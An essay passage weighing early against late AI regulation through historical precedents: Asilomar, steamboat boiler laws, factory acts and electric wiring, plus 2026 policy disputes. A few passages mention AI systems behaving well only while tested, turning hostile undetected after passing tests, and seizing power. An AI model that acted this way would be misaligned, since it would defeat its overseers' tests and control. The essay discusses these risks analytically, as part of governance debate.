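The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser think the usual account gives the scientists too much credit. Mayor Alfred Vellucci opened a public hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the evening in June 1976 when the NIH guidelines came out. Harvard needed the city's permission to build a recombinant DNA laboratory, according to the Science History Institute's *Distillations* podcast. The council asked the university not to begin the research until the city had decided whether to ban it.

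A review board of mostly non-scientists met in public twice a week that autumn. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted an ordinance that added site inspections and a city biohazards committee to the federal requirements. Several other university towns, including Ann Arbor and Princeton, also held debates.

Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn lasting public trust. They also credit the ordinance with helping to make Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. That is harder to establish, because Cambridge already had Harvard and MIT, and the industry also flourished around San Francisco, where Genentech began. It is also unclear whether the hearings made the research safer, since the feared accidents did not happen anywhere. But the hearings gave people who lived near the laboratories a say in a risk they would have shared.

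*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts genetic engineering with the lie detector. American courts mostly kept lie detector results out of trials, but other users faced few limits. By 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to job applicants. Congress banned most of this testing in 1988, so late control did work, but by then people had been losing jobs over unreliable results for decades.

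Many of the scientists preferred self-policing partly because they wanted to keep Congress from regulating them. Berg and Watson both noticed that colleagues thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. A Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar, as Vermeer notes, but the Soviet Union was already starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in germ weapons. In 2018 a Chinese scientist broke his country's rules by creating gene-edited babies, and colleagues who knew did not stop him.

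Asilomar had some advantages that AI lacks. The field was small, and the NIH could cut off the funding of most researchers who ignored the guidelines. Nobody had a product to sell yet, so commercial stakes were low, but they were growing. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the NIH rules in the race to produce insulin.

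Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most universities did, partly because they could afford to. She also reports Berg's view that Congress and the public lost interest in a ban once they expected commercial products. Berg advises publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies get involved.

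### Was the precaution needed?

Most scientists now agree that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe. The precautions may still have been wise, because a precaution against an unlikely disaster will usually look unnecessary afterwards.

Suppose that in 1974 the chance of a serious epidemic was one in 100, that rules would have averted half the harm, and that a warning would have come too late. The rules were then worth having if the epidemic would have done more than 200 times as much harm as the rules did. Yet there was a 99% chance of no epidemic, in which case critics could have called the rules a waste. The rules should be judged by whether the scientists' fears were reasonable given what they knew, and Grace reports that scientists still disagree about this.

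She also doubts that the safeguards would have been strong enough against an extreme danger. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. That would halve the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches, but it would only delay disaster by about a month if the germ could end civilisation. Security that only halves the rate of theft of dangerous AI models would have the same weakness.

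### Calls to pause AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed it, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company the same year.

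The biologists asked for less than the 2023 letter did, and they were in a better position to get it. They named particular experiments, planned a conference to decide what came next, and were leaders of the field they wanted to restrain. Berg had already given up one of his own experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 letter did not run the laboratories whose work they wanted to stop, and those laboratories faced pressure from investors and competitors.

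ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that senior employees of those companies made a similar appeal in July 2026, urging the US government to slow development so that safety and security could catch up. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) describes the petition as coming after AI models "broke loose", whereas the biologists acted before any such incident.

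In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown because he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI said it would also let evaluators in. This is closer to what happened in 1974 than the 2023 letter was, because the people asking for restraint were building the technology. But outside access is a form of inspection, which a company can allow without slowing down.

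Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, calls slowing down a collective action problem, since nobody wants to do it unless everyone does. Some companies don't want to slow down at all. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that a few days after Amodei's appeal, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips most AI companies use, told a conference, "Run as fast as you can." Competing companies that agree to delay products may also break competition law, which university laboratories did not have to worry about.

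AI has no single funder that could do what the NIH did. The nearest substitutes are probably the power to license models and control over the supply of chips. Anthropic's head of public policy asked for something like both when he called for a national law that could block unsafe models and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. He may be wrong about the motive, but Asilomar's critics similarly objected to experts writing the rules for their own field. The Cambridge board is one way to address that objection.

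### The Human Genome Project as a rival model

Some writers prefer another precedent from genetics, the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read all human DNA that ran from 1990 to 2003. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons has steered policy badly. She wants governments to support an open language model for civic institutions, and thinks safety institutes are too narrow a response because they don't build anything for the public. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) makes a similar proposal, and notes that the genome project had a programme on ethical, legal and social issues from the start.

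The public genome project also had a head start. In Scientific American's *Reflections on the 20th Anniversary of the First Publication*, the biologist Craig Venter recalls that an equipment maker offered him $300 million in 1998 to set up a rival company, Celera. By then the public project had been running for eight years and was releasing its data every day, which made it hard for Celera to gain control of the genome. A public AI project, by contrast, would have to catch up with companies that are already far ahead.

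The Human Genome Project is a better guide to who should own a technology than to how to make it safe. Its ethics programme funded research but had no power to stop anything. Publishing the genome also did little to help anyone cause harm. By contrast, people who download an open AI model can remove its safeguards, and its makers can't recall the copies.

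## Steam, factories and electricity: the case for rules that follow use

Steam power and electricity spread into almost every trade, whereas recombinant DNA was a single technique, and one agency funded most of the people who used it. No government tried to write one set of rules for steam or for electricity. Lawmakers dealt separately with boilers on passenger boats, children's hours in cotton mills and wires over city streets, usually after people had suffered. Several writers think AI is more like these technologies than like a bomb, and that governments should therefore regulate its uses one at a time, as harms appear.

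### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies allow it "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reprints the company's reasons. Dario Amodei wrote that some AI surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up, and that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company.

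Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes Stratechery, uses the comparison against him by arguing that if a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy that company. Thompson does not want that to happen to Anthropic, but he thinks the company has to leave such decisions to Congress and the president.

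Dwarkesh Patel answered Thompson on 11 March in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation itself. Thompson's logic, he says, would have allowed a government during the industrial revolution to requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer who refused its terms. Industrialisation also produced aerial bombing and chemical weapons, and Patel says societies restricted those weapons and left the rest of industry alone. He would similarly ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance. He adds that the Pentagon could buy from one of Anthropic's competitors, but he would agree that a company should not stay in private hands if it were the only one able to build robot armies.

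Patel oversimplifies the history. Free societies did take control of industry in wartime. Britain's Munitions of War Act of 1915 limited the profits of arms factories and stopped their workers from leaving freely, and the US government ran the country's railways from 1917 to 1920. Bans on particular weapons have a mixed record. In 1899 governments agreed not to use gas shells and, for five years, not to drop explosives from balloons. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and bombers destroyed cities in the Second. A new ban on gas in 1925 held better, although Italy and Japan broke it. Its better record gives some support to rules that follow experience, although that experience included the gas deaths of the First World War.

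Patel writes that he is in some ways glad the dispute happened in 2026. He thinks the armed forces probably do not yet rely on AI for critical work, but expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the military, government and business within 20 years. The dispute gives people a chance to decide whom these systems should obey while the stakes are still fairly low. So although he wants rules on particular uses to come after harm has occurred, he wants to settle the question of obedience early, much as the history of hired armies suggests.

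Patel's example of surveillance also leaves little time for rules that follow use. American law already lets the government buy a lot of personal data without a warrant, and people have kept some privacy mainly because no agency could go through it all. Patel estimates that AI could check a frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year. If the price falls tenfold each year, it will be $300 million after two years.

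Patel objects to a powerful AI regulator because he thinks officials would abuse it. Terms like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a government could use them to ban a model for refusing to help with surveillance. The Pentagon had already used a law against Anthropic that was meant to keep Huawei parts out of American equipment, and had threatened to use another from the Korean War. But Patel thinks some regulation is probably inevitable, and admits that he doesn't know how to design it safely. The courts have not settled how far the government may go. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a California court found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

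### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for treating AI like earlier inventions is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must turn models into products, users must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. In their newsletter of the same name, they argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when engineers develop it, so governments have many chances to shape the outcome and need to worry less about how fast models improve.

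Economic history supports the claim about slow adoption. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, finds that general-purpose technologies usually change the economy gradually and unevenly, though he allows that AI could be a rarer kind of revolution if it replaces human labour in most fields. Steam's main economic gains came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engine went on sale, according to an article the IMF published (2025). *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that the time from breakthrough to first usable product has shortened, from fourteen years for electricity to six for both computing and AI.

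Slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. They still oppose heavy restrictions on developers, because they think these would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months. They would rather make targets harder to attack, for instance by testing the software of hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This work has to begin before the attacks do, and they say the US government has done too little of it. They therefore support a good deal of early action, most of it outside the AI companies.

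Garfinkel had raised a more basic doubt about early action in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well, and thought it unclear whether this man could have done much that would foreseeably improve today's world. Unlike Hanson's planner in 1500, the Englishman could have visited a cotton mill and watched a steam engine run. But Garfinkel set a very high standard, because he was asking where people who care about the distant future should put their effort. By that standard, a law that protected children in 1810 would hardly count. Most people who want to govern AI also care about the next few decades, and on that timescale the history of steam is more encouraging.

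### Steamboat boilers

In the early nineteenth century, steamboats carried passengers and freight along the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers. Their high-pressure engines were cheap and powerful, but their boilers sometimes exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate of 3,270 deaths across the United States between 1816 and 1848.

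Congress mostly reacted to major accidents. After an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, a bill to consider banning high-pressure boilers did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. In five years of experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry, the researchers disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But few people on the rivers read their report, and confusion about what caused the explosions continued into the 1840s.

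Alabama had already begun requiring inspections in 1826, and at least five other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law that summer. The law required skilled inspectors with no financial interest in making steam engines, but their only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each inspection. It set no standard for inspections, and a visual check could not find most weaknesses anyway. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had little money to pay damages.

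Congress replaced this system in 1852. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat had to carry a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering, and its boilers had to be made of iron stamped to show its quality.

*Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. That is hard to reconcile with the data of Langlois and colleagues, which imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852. The higher figure may include other waters or other kinds of accident. Multiplying their accident rates by their estimates of traffic gives these approximate totals for the western rivers:

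| Period | Federal law | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until July 1838 | 90 | 940 | 26 |
| 1839–1852 | Weak law of 1838 | 150 | 1,560 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | Strong law of 1852 | 47 | 580 | 3 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer well before the strong law of 1852. Langlois and colleagues find no effect from the 1838 law, and credit the early improvement to better machinery and perhaps to closer supervision, as more boats came to have a single owner. But the 1852 law did make a difference. Their model implies that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 instead of 47.

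The delay between the two laws led to many deaths. If the 1852 rules had applied from 1839 and had cut deaths by the same proportion as they later cut explosions, they would have prevented about 1,000 of the 1,560 deaths in the middle row. This estimate is probably too high, because some safety equipment, such as pumps that kept the boilers full while a boat stood at the dock, became practical only around 1850. The 1852 rules also contained mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes how working engineers revolted against a safety device that the Treasury introduced under the 1852 law.

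Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have saved more lives through research than through regulation. Congress could have spread the Franklin Institute's findings more widely in the 1830s without restricting anyone. The Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the findings, but only in 1849.

### Children in the mills

Britain passed its first factory law when the technology was much newer. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* says that about 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills in 1800, many of them orphans whom parish authorities had sent far from home. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner, promoted an act in 1802 that limited them to twelve hours a day, banned night work and required employers to teach them to read and write.

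Under the UK Parliament's *1802 Factory Act*, local magistrates had to appoint two visitors each year to check the mills. The historian Joanna Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first but then lost interest. The visitors seldom reported, and mill owners increasingly failed to register. Peel was one of the few who continued to register.

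New technology also made the act outdated by the next decade. The act mainly protected apprentices, whom owners needed because early mills ran on water power and often stood in remote valleys. As steam engines let owners build in towns, they could hire local children who lived with their parents, and the act's limit on hours did not apply to these children.

Parliament tried again in 1819. The new act banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day, but left enforcement to the magistrates, according to the Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*. UK Parliament notes that an act of 1831 extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under eighteen, again without a way to enforce it.

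The act of 1833 finally created salaried inspectors, who could enter mills and impose fines. Children under thirteen could work no more than nine hours a day and had to attend school for two hours. The Peel Web traces the idea of inspectors to manufacturers who gave evidence to the royal commission. They may have wanted protection from competitors who ignored the law. There were only four inspectors at first, and The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* describes early enforcement as limited. But the act also required annual reports, according to UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833*, so the government now had regular evidence from people the mill owners did not pay.

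Child labour later declined, although historians disagree about how much the law contributed. Economic Historian's *Child Labor Laws in the UK* (2021) reports that owners exploited loopholes but that the proportion of children at work fell dramatically over fifty years. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued that better machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour. Tuttle, an economic historian, cites Ivy Pinchbeck's point that hours and conditions had been just as bad when families worked at home. Child labour existed before factories, but factories brought the children together in places that an inspector could visit.

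An apprentice who was eight in 1802 was nearly forty when the first inspectors started work. Members of Parliament had known enough to legislate in 1802, so ignorance does not explain the delay. The owners had influence, while the children who worked for them had no vote. In the decision model, society acts once it has clear evidence of danger, but for three decades Parliament legislated without effective enforcement.

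### Electric wires

Electricity in New York followed the same pattern. A state law of 1884 ordered companies to bury their overhead wires by 1885, but they largely ignored it. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire and died in front of a lunchtime crowd, his body caught in the wires above the street, and within months the city was cutting wires down.

Rules for buildings came largely from fire insurers, who had to pay for the damage. They backed a testing laboratory in Chicago in 1894, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and others agreed on the first National Electrical Code. It dealt with particular hazards, such as bad insulation and overloaded wires, and could be revised as equipment changed.

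Britain had meanwhile made an early rule about ownership. From 1882, local councils could buy out an electricity company after 21 years, paying only for its physical assets. Many people blamed this rule for scaring off investors, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

### Did wages stand still?

Inspectors could test a boiler or count the hours a child worked, but some of the biggest complaints about industrialisation concerned its effect on workers as a class. According to Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per worker in Britain rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. Wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century.

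Other economic historians dispute the pause. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) that working-class living standards had improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure prices, since a small error in the cost of bread or rent changes the result.

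If Allen is right, rules that follow use did not address a harm that lasted sixty years. No single factory or machine caused it, so lawmakers had no particular use to regulate. In 1812 Parliament responded to attacks on textile machinery by making them punishable by death. Trade unions were illegal until 1824, and most working men could not vote until 1867 or later.

Workers gained ground later partly because employers needed their labour and politicians came to need their votes. If AI replaced most human labour, workers might have less of this leverage, an argument *Gradual Disempowerment* makes about states. The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no general loss of work, but they do find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers.

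### Boilers did not hide their faults

Pressure tests worked on steam boilers because a boiler has no aims and behaves the same way during a test as it does when powering a riverboat. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well only while being checked, as Forethought warns about secretly loyal models. Inspectors of AI would then need something better than an equivalent test.

AI also differs from steam engines in that it may be able to design its own successors. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that new technologies normally go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up, as coal mining and meatpacking did. But he writes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI has a 60 per cent chance of being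 able to improve itself by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the technology. They acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but that prediction already looks fragile. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on a broader set of questions. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points a question. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption could still hold despite such results, but there is less reason to be confident that human experts will keep an advantage over AI.

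The size of the harm matters even more. The *Moselle* explosion killed 151 people, but other boats kept running while Congress considered what to do, and people could learn from each explosion. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses nuclear technology as a guide to irreversible global risks and industrialisation as a guide to work and the economy. This seems right. A faulty AI system for reading X-rays is much like a bad boiler, and a hospital regulator can learn from its mistakes. But an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic might cause more harm in its first incident than steamboats did in half a century.

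Industrialisation also caused a harm that was global and slow to appear. Burning coal added carbon dioxide to the air from the beginning, and in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that the gas could warm the planet. He thought the warming would be slow and pleasant. By the time governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, almost every economy depended on fossil fuels. No accident had forced them to act, and even boilers that worked properly had added to the warming.

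Garfinkel faced a similar problem when someone at his 2018 talk objected that AI, unlike a steam engine, solves problems by itself. Garfinkel agreed that people might keep handing over responsibility until machines were in control and nobody could reverse it. He did not expect this soon, and said that if the handover took a thousand years, people today could do little to influence it. This reason to doubt early action would be much weaker if the handover took only a few decades.

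## The case for waiting until the problems can be seen

Robin Hanson would put off most work on controlling AI, even though he expects the change to be fast once it begins. In 2023 he wrote that the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. Afterwards the economy might double every few months, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. Hanson bases his case for delay on how people learn to control things, on past false alarms, and on how innovations spread, so it does not depend on Garfinkel's thousand-year handover.

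### What a planner can learn in advance

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. He thinks it would have been silly to tell them to start training experts. He made the same point in 2023 with a comparison to the year 1500.

Hanson reasons from how engineers find faults. Before they build a nuclear plant, they study the design and ask what would happen if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both at once. Most of the failures they imagine never happen, so Hanson accepts that foresight is possible, but only when there is a particular design to study. He thinks 100 people, or perhaps only ten, are enough to think about AI in the abstract and notice when practical work should begin. Until then, he thinks everyone else should save their money. At 5 per cent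 a year, money set aside now would grow to about 2.65 times its original value in twenty years, and people could spend it on problems they can see.

In terms of the decision model, Hanson argues that *a*, the share of the loss that early rules avert, is low, and that *K*, the cost of acting now, includes the better work that the same money could have paid for later.

The comparison with 1500 is weaker if the danger is near. Hanson says the time to build a field is just before people need it, and in 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too long, because AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone writing rules for the systems of 2030 can study their working predecessors, which nobody in 1500 could do.

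Governments have also failed to control weapons whose dangers they foresaw. Some recognized the dangers of gas shells and bombing from balloons years ahead and renounced both in 1899, but could not hold each other to the agreement. Some old rules about command have outlasted the weapons of their time. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and the US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Both rules predate tanks and aircraft, and still bind governments that have them. Hanson's comparison is persuasive about technical standards for AI, but much less so about who may command it.

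### Earlier scares about automation

Hanson says bursts of anxiety about automation have occurred roughly every thirty years since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations convinced some people that machines would soon do all human work. In 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. American unemployment fell from 5.2 per cent that year to 3.6 per cent in 1968. Hanson also studied twenty years of workers' ratings of how automated their jobs were, covering some 800 kinds of American job. He found that increases in a job's automation had almost no effect on wages or on the number of people doing it.

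This is an argument that p, the chance that the danger is real, is low. But the three earlier bursts he lists, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, are a small sample. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that an alarm is real at one in five when the previous three were false. The rule assumes that the alarms are all alike and that nobody knows anything else about them, so it doesn't give an estimate for AI. It does show that three false alarms are too few to make p close to zero.

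The earlier scares were also mostly about jobs, whereas Hanson uses them to answer fears of losing control. In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a discussion of his argument, one contributor replies that everything depends on which trends you extrapolate. You would expect another false alarm if you extended the record of past ones, but perhaps not if you extended the growth in what AI can do.

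Hanson also worries that false alarms reduce credibility. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, so people may ignore them when it is. In the model, early alarm would lower w, the chance of warning in time, because people would learn to dismiss warnings. Amodei gives this some support in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 caused a backlash and political gridlock by demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The damage does not seem to have lasted, though. By the middle of 2026, three-quarters of Americans in the poll Ferguson cites wanted AI regulated, and in September Amodei himself was calling for a slowdown.

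### No project leaps far ahead

Hanson's case depends mostly on the premise that no single AI project will get far ahead of all the others. He has argued about this for more than a decade with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI. In Yudkowsky's scenario, known as "foom", a small project finds one very powerful idea, and its AI quickly becomes stronger than the rest of the world. Hanson agrees that people would have to prepare early for that, since they could not know when it would happen and could do nothing afterwards.

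He thinks it very unlikely, because so much would have to go wrong together. The project would have to keep its idea secret while its AI grew. The AI would have to be an agent with its own plans and be able to coordinate its own enormous operations. After passing every earlier test, it would have to turn hostile without the testers noticing or being able to stop it.

Hanson argues that most innovation comes in small pieces. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the most-cited papers in any academic field account for only a small share of its citations. He calls progress that comes in large pieces "lumpy", and he shows why lumpiness matters for timing. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If a single discovery would produce it, the chance is about half a per cent every year, starting now, and Hanson considers that high enough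 to act on. But if it takes 100 separate steps of about two years each, delays at some steps will largely cancel out quick progress at others, so the total time will probably be within about 20 years of 200, and there is almost no chance of it arriving next year.

The premise also implies that the damage would be limited. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson describes an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole company or army could do more harm before its owners cut off its supplies. But people already live with the risk of coups, and other companies and armies limit what any one can do. Liability insurance can compensate bystanders. Hanson expects AI to be harder to control than human managers, but thinks people would still have a rich future even if the cost of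 imperfect control rose two- or fourfold.

In the model, this makes w high and L, the loss if nobody acts, small. If L is 10 instead of 1,000 and the other invented figures stay the same, the expected loss is 20.7 from acting now and at most 2.4 from waiting, whatever the chance of a warning.

So far the premise has held up better than Hanson's forecast of a century. Anthropic expected rivals to match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months, and Ord found that nuclear secrets leaked about as fast. But steady progress can also be quick. If each of the 100 steps took two months, all of them would take less than seventeen years, and none would look like a leap. Small failures would give plenty of warning, but lawmakers might not have time to act on it. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Myerson (2026) fears that people may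 discover AI's potential for harm only when they can no longer avert it.

L can also be large without a leap. Hanson's taxi firms and armies fail one at a time, whereas thousands of organisations running copies of the same model could fail together. Insurance only helps if someone can pay, and many steamboat owners could not pay for even one exploded boiler. Hanson himself accepts that waiting is not always best. He says people can wait for car crashes before working on car safety, because crashes are small, local and frequent, but for some weapons it is better to have a treaty before anyone builds them. He doubts that AI will cause many problems that need such early action.

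### The chain of beliefs behind SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models to prevent harms on the scale of $500 million or more. The governor vetoed it that September. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024) that the bill was premature. Its supporters mostly agreed that existing models were not dangerous enough to need it, but they feared that by the time dangerous models arrived, it would be too late to pass a law. Ball replied that this fear depends on three beliefs, the second of which can be true in any of four ways.

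| Belief | Ball's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Models will go from nearly harmless to catastrophic in one jump | The most believable of the three, since a slightly better hacker may reach a far more valuable target |
| 2a. The most advanced models will be open from the start | Closed companies lead, and nobody sensible would spend billions on a dangerous model and give it away |
| 2b. Closed companies will control them badly | These companies monitor users and have already cut off some who broke the rules |
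| 2c. Open developers will soon release models that are just as dangerous | Meta and Mistral have investors and reputations to protect, and Meta tests for such dangers |
| 2d. A hostile group or state will build one | Possible for a state, but a Californian law would not stop it |
| 3. Policymakers will stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months this takes | Governments act fast when they feel threatened |

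His main evidence on the third belief is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the federal government took radical control of daily life within weeks and spent trillions of dollars. He adds that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to seize an AI company's computers, intellectual property and even office furniture. He admits that governments have done badly with slow crises such as the federal debt.

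Ball's chain is an estimate of 1 − w, the chance that warning does not come in time. Suppose the first belief has a 50 per cent chance of being true, each of the four routes 20 per cent, and the third belief 20 per cent. The chance of at least one route is then 59 per cent, so the chance of the whole chain is about 6 per cent and w is 0.94. But Ball's third belief is stronger than it needs to be, because policymakers can be alarmed and still act too late or do the wrong thing. If the third belief is widened to include those cases and its chance rises to 60 per cent, w falls to 0.82. Ball's conclusion still holds, because that is far above the level at which waiting is the better choice on the model's original figures.

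### Fast, but after the damage had begun

The pandemic is a better guide to b, the share of the loss that late rules avert. The United States confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020, and President Trump declared a national emergency nearly eight weeks later. By then the virus was spreading too widely to contain. The vaccines that followed saved a great many lives, so late action still averted part of the loss.

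Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written for years about the effects of advanced AI, discussed the failures surrounding COVID-19 on the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2024. Experts already knew that pandemics recur and, from two earlier outbreaks, that coronaviruses were a likely source. The US Centers for Disease Control then botched its test for the virus while preventing others from testing, so local officials could not trace infections. Shulman puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and thinks it would have been worth spending $100 billion in a single year to prevent a pandemic the following year.

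If late rules achieve only half as much, so that b falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the disaster is ten times as large as in the original example, waiting is better only when w is above about 0.94. Under these assumptions, Ball's own version of the chain makes waiting and acting now nearly equal, and the corrected version favours acting now.

Ball's two reasons for waiting are also in some tension. He expects later rules to be better because lawmakers will have evidence and can fit the rules to the real risks. But he also says that a government that feels threatened "tends to lash out aggressively", and a government acting that way is unlikely to fit its rules carefully. In the model, a panicked response would raise K′, the cost of late rules. An AI company facing seizure would also have customers, investors and perhaps the armed forces on its side, whereas no company depended on the virus for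 its income.

### Saving a pause for later

Shulman takes the danger of AI much more seriously than Hanson does, but he did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He thinks a pause would help most when AI can automate improving AI. Progress would then be extremely fast, and AI might be capable of seizing power or undermining nuclear deterrence. Having six months instead of two to make such a system safe could decide the outcome. By then there would also be clear evidence of what AI could do, so more people would support a pause.

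He fears that an early voluntary pause would use up a willingness to slow down that will be needed later. If only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain ground on them, and the same would happen between countries. Careful developers would give up a lead that might have let them slow down at the critical time. He thinks a binding agreement among all the great powers would be much more suitable, and the best outcome he describes is an international deal that controls the pace of progress when AI is close to fully automating AI research.

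In the model's terms, Shulman thinks that the same restraint averts a larger share of the loss if it comes later, so b is greater than a. That favours waiting only if somebody notices when the critical period begins. He therefore supported President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report on the training of powerful models. Reporting cost the companies little and would have let the government step in as evidence appeared. Early measures like this raise w. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

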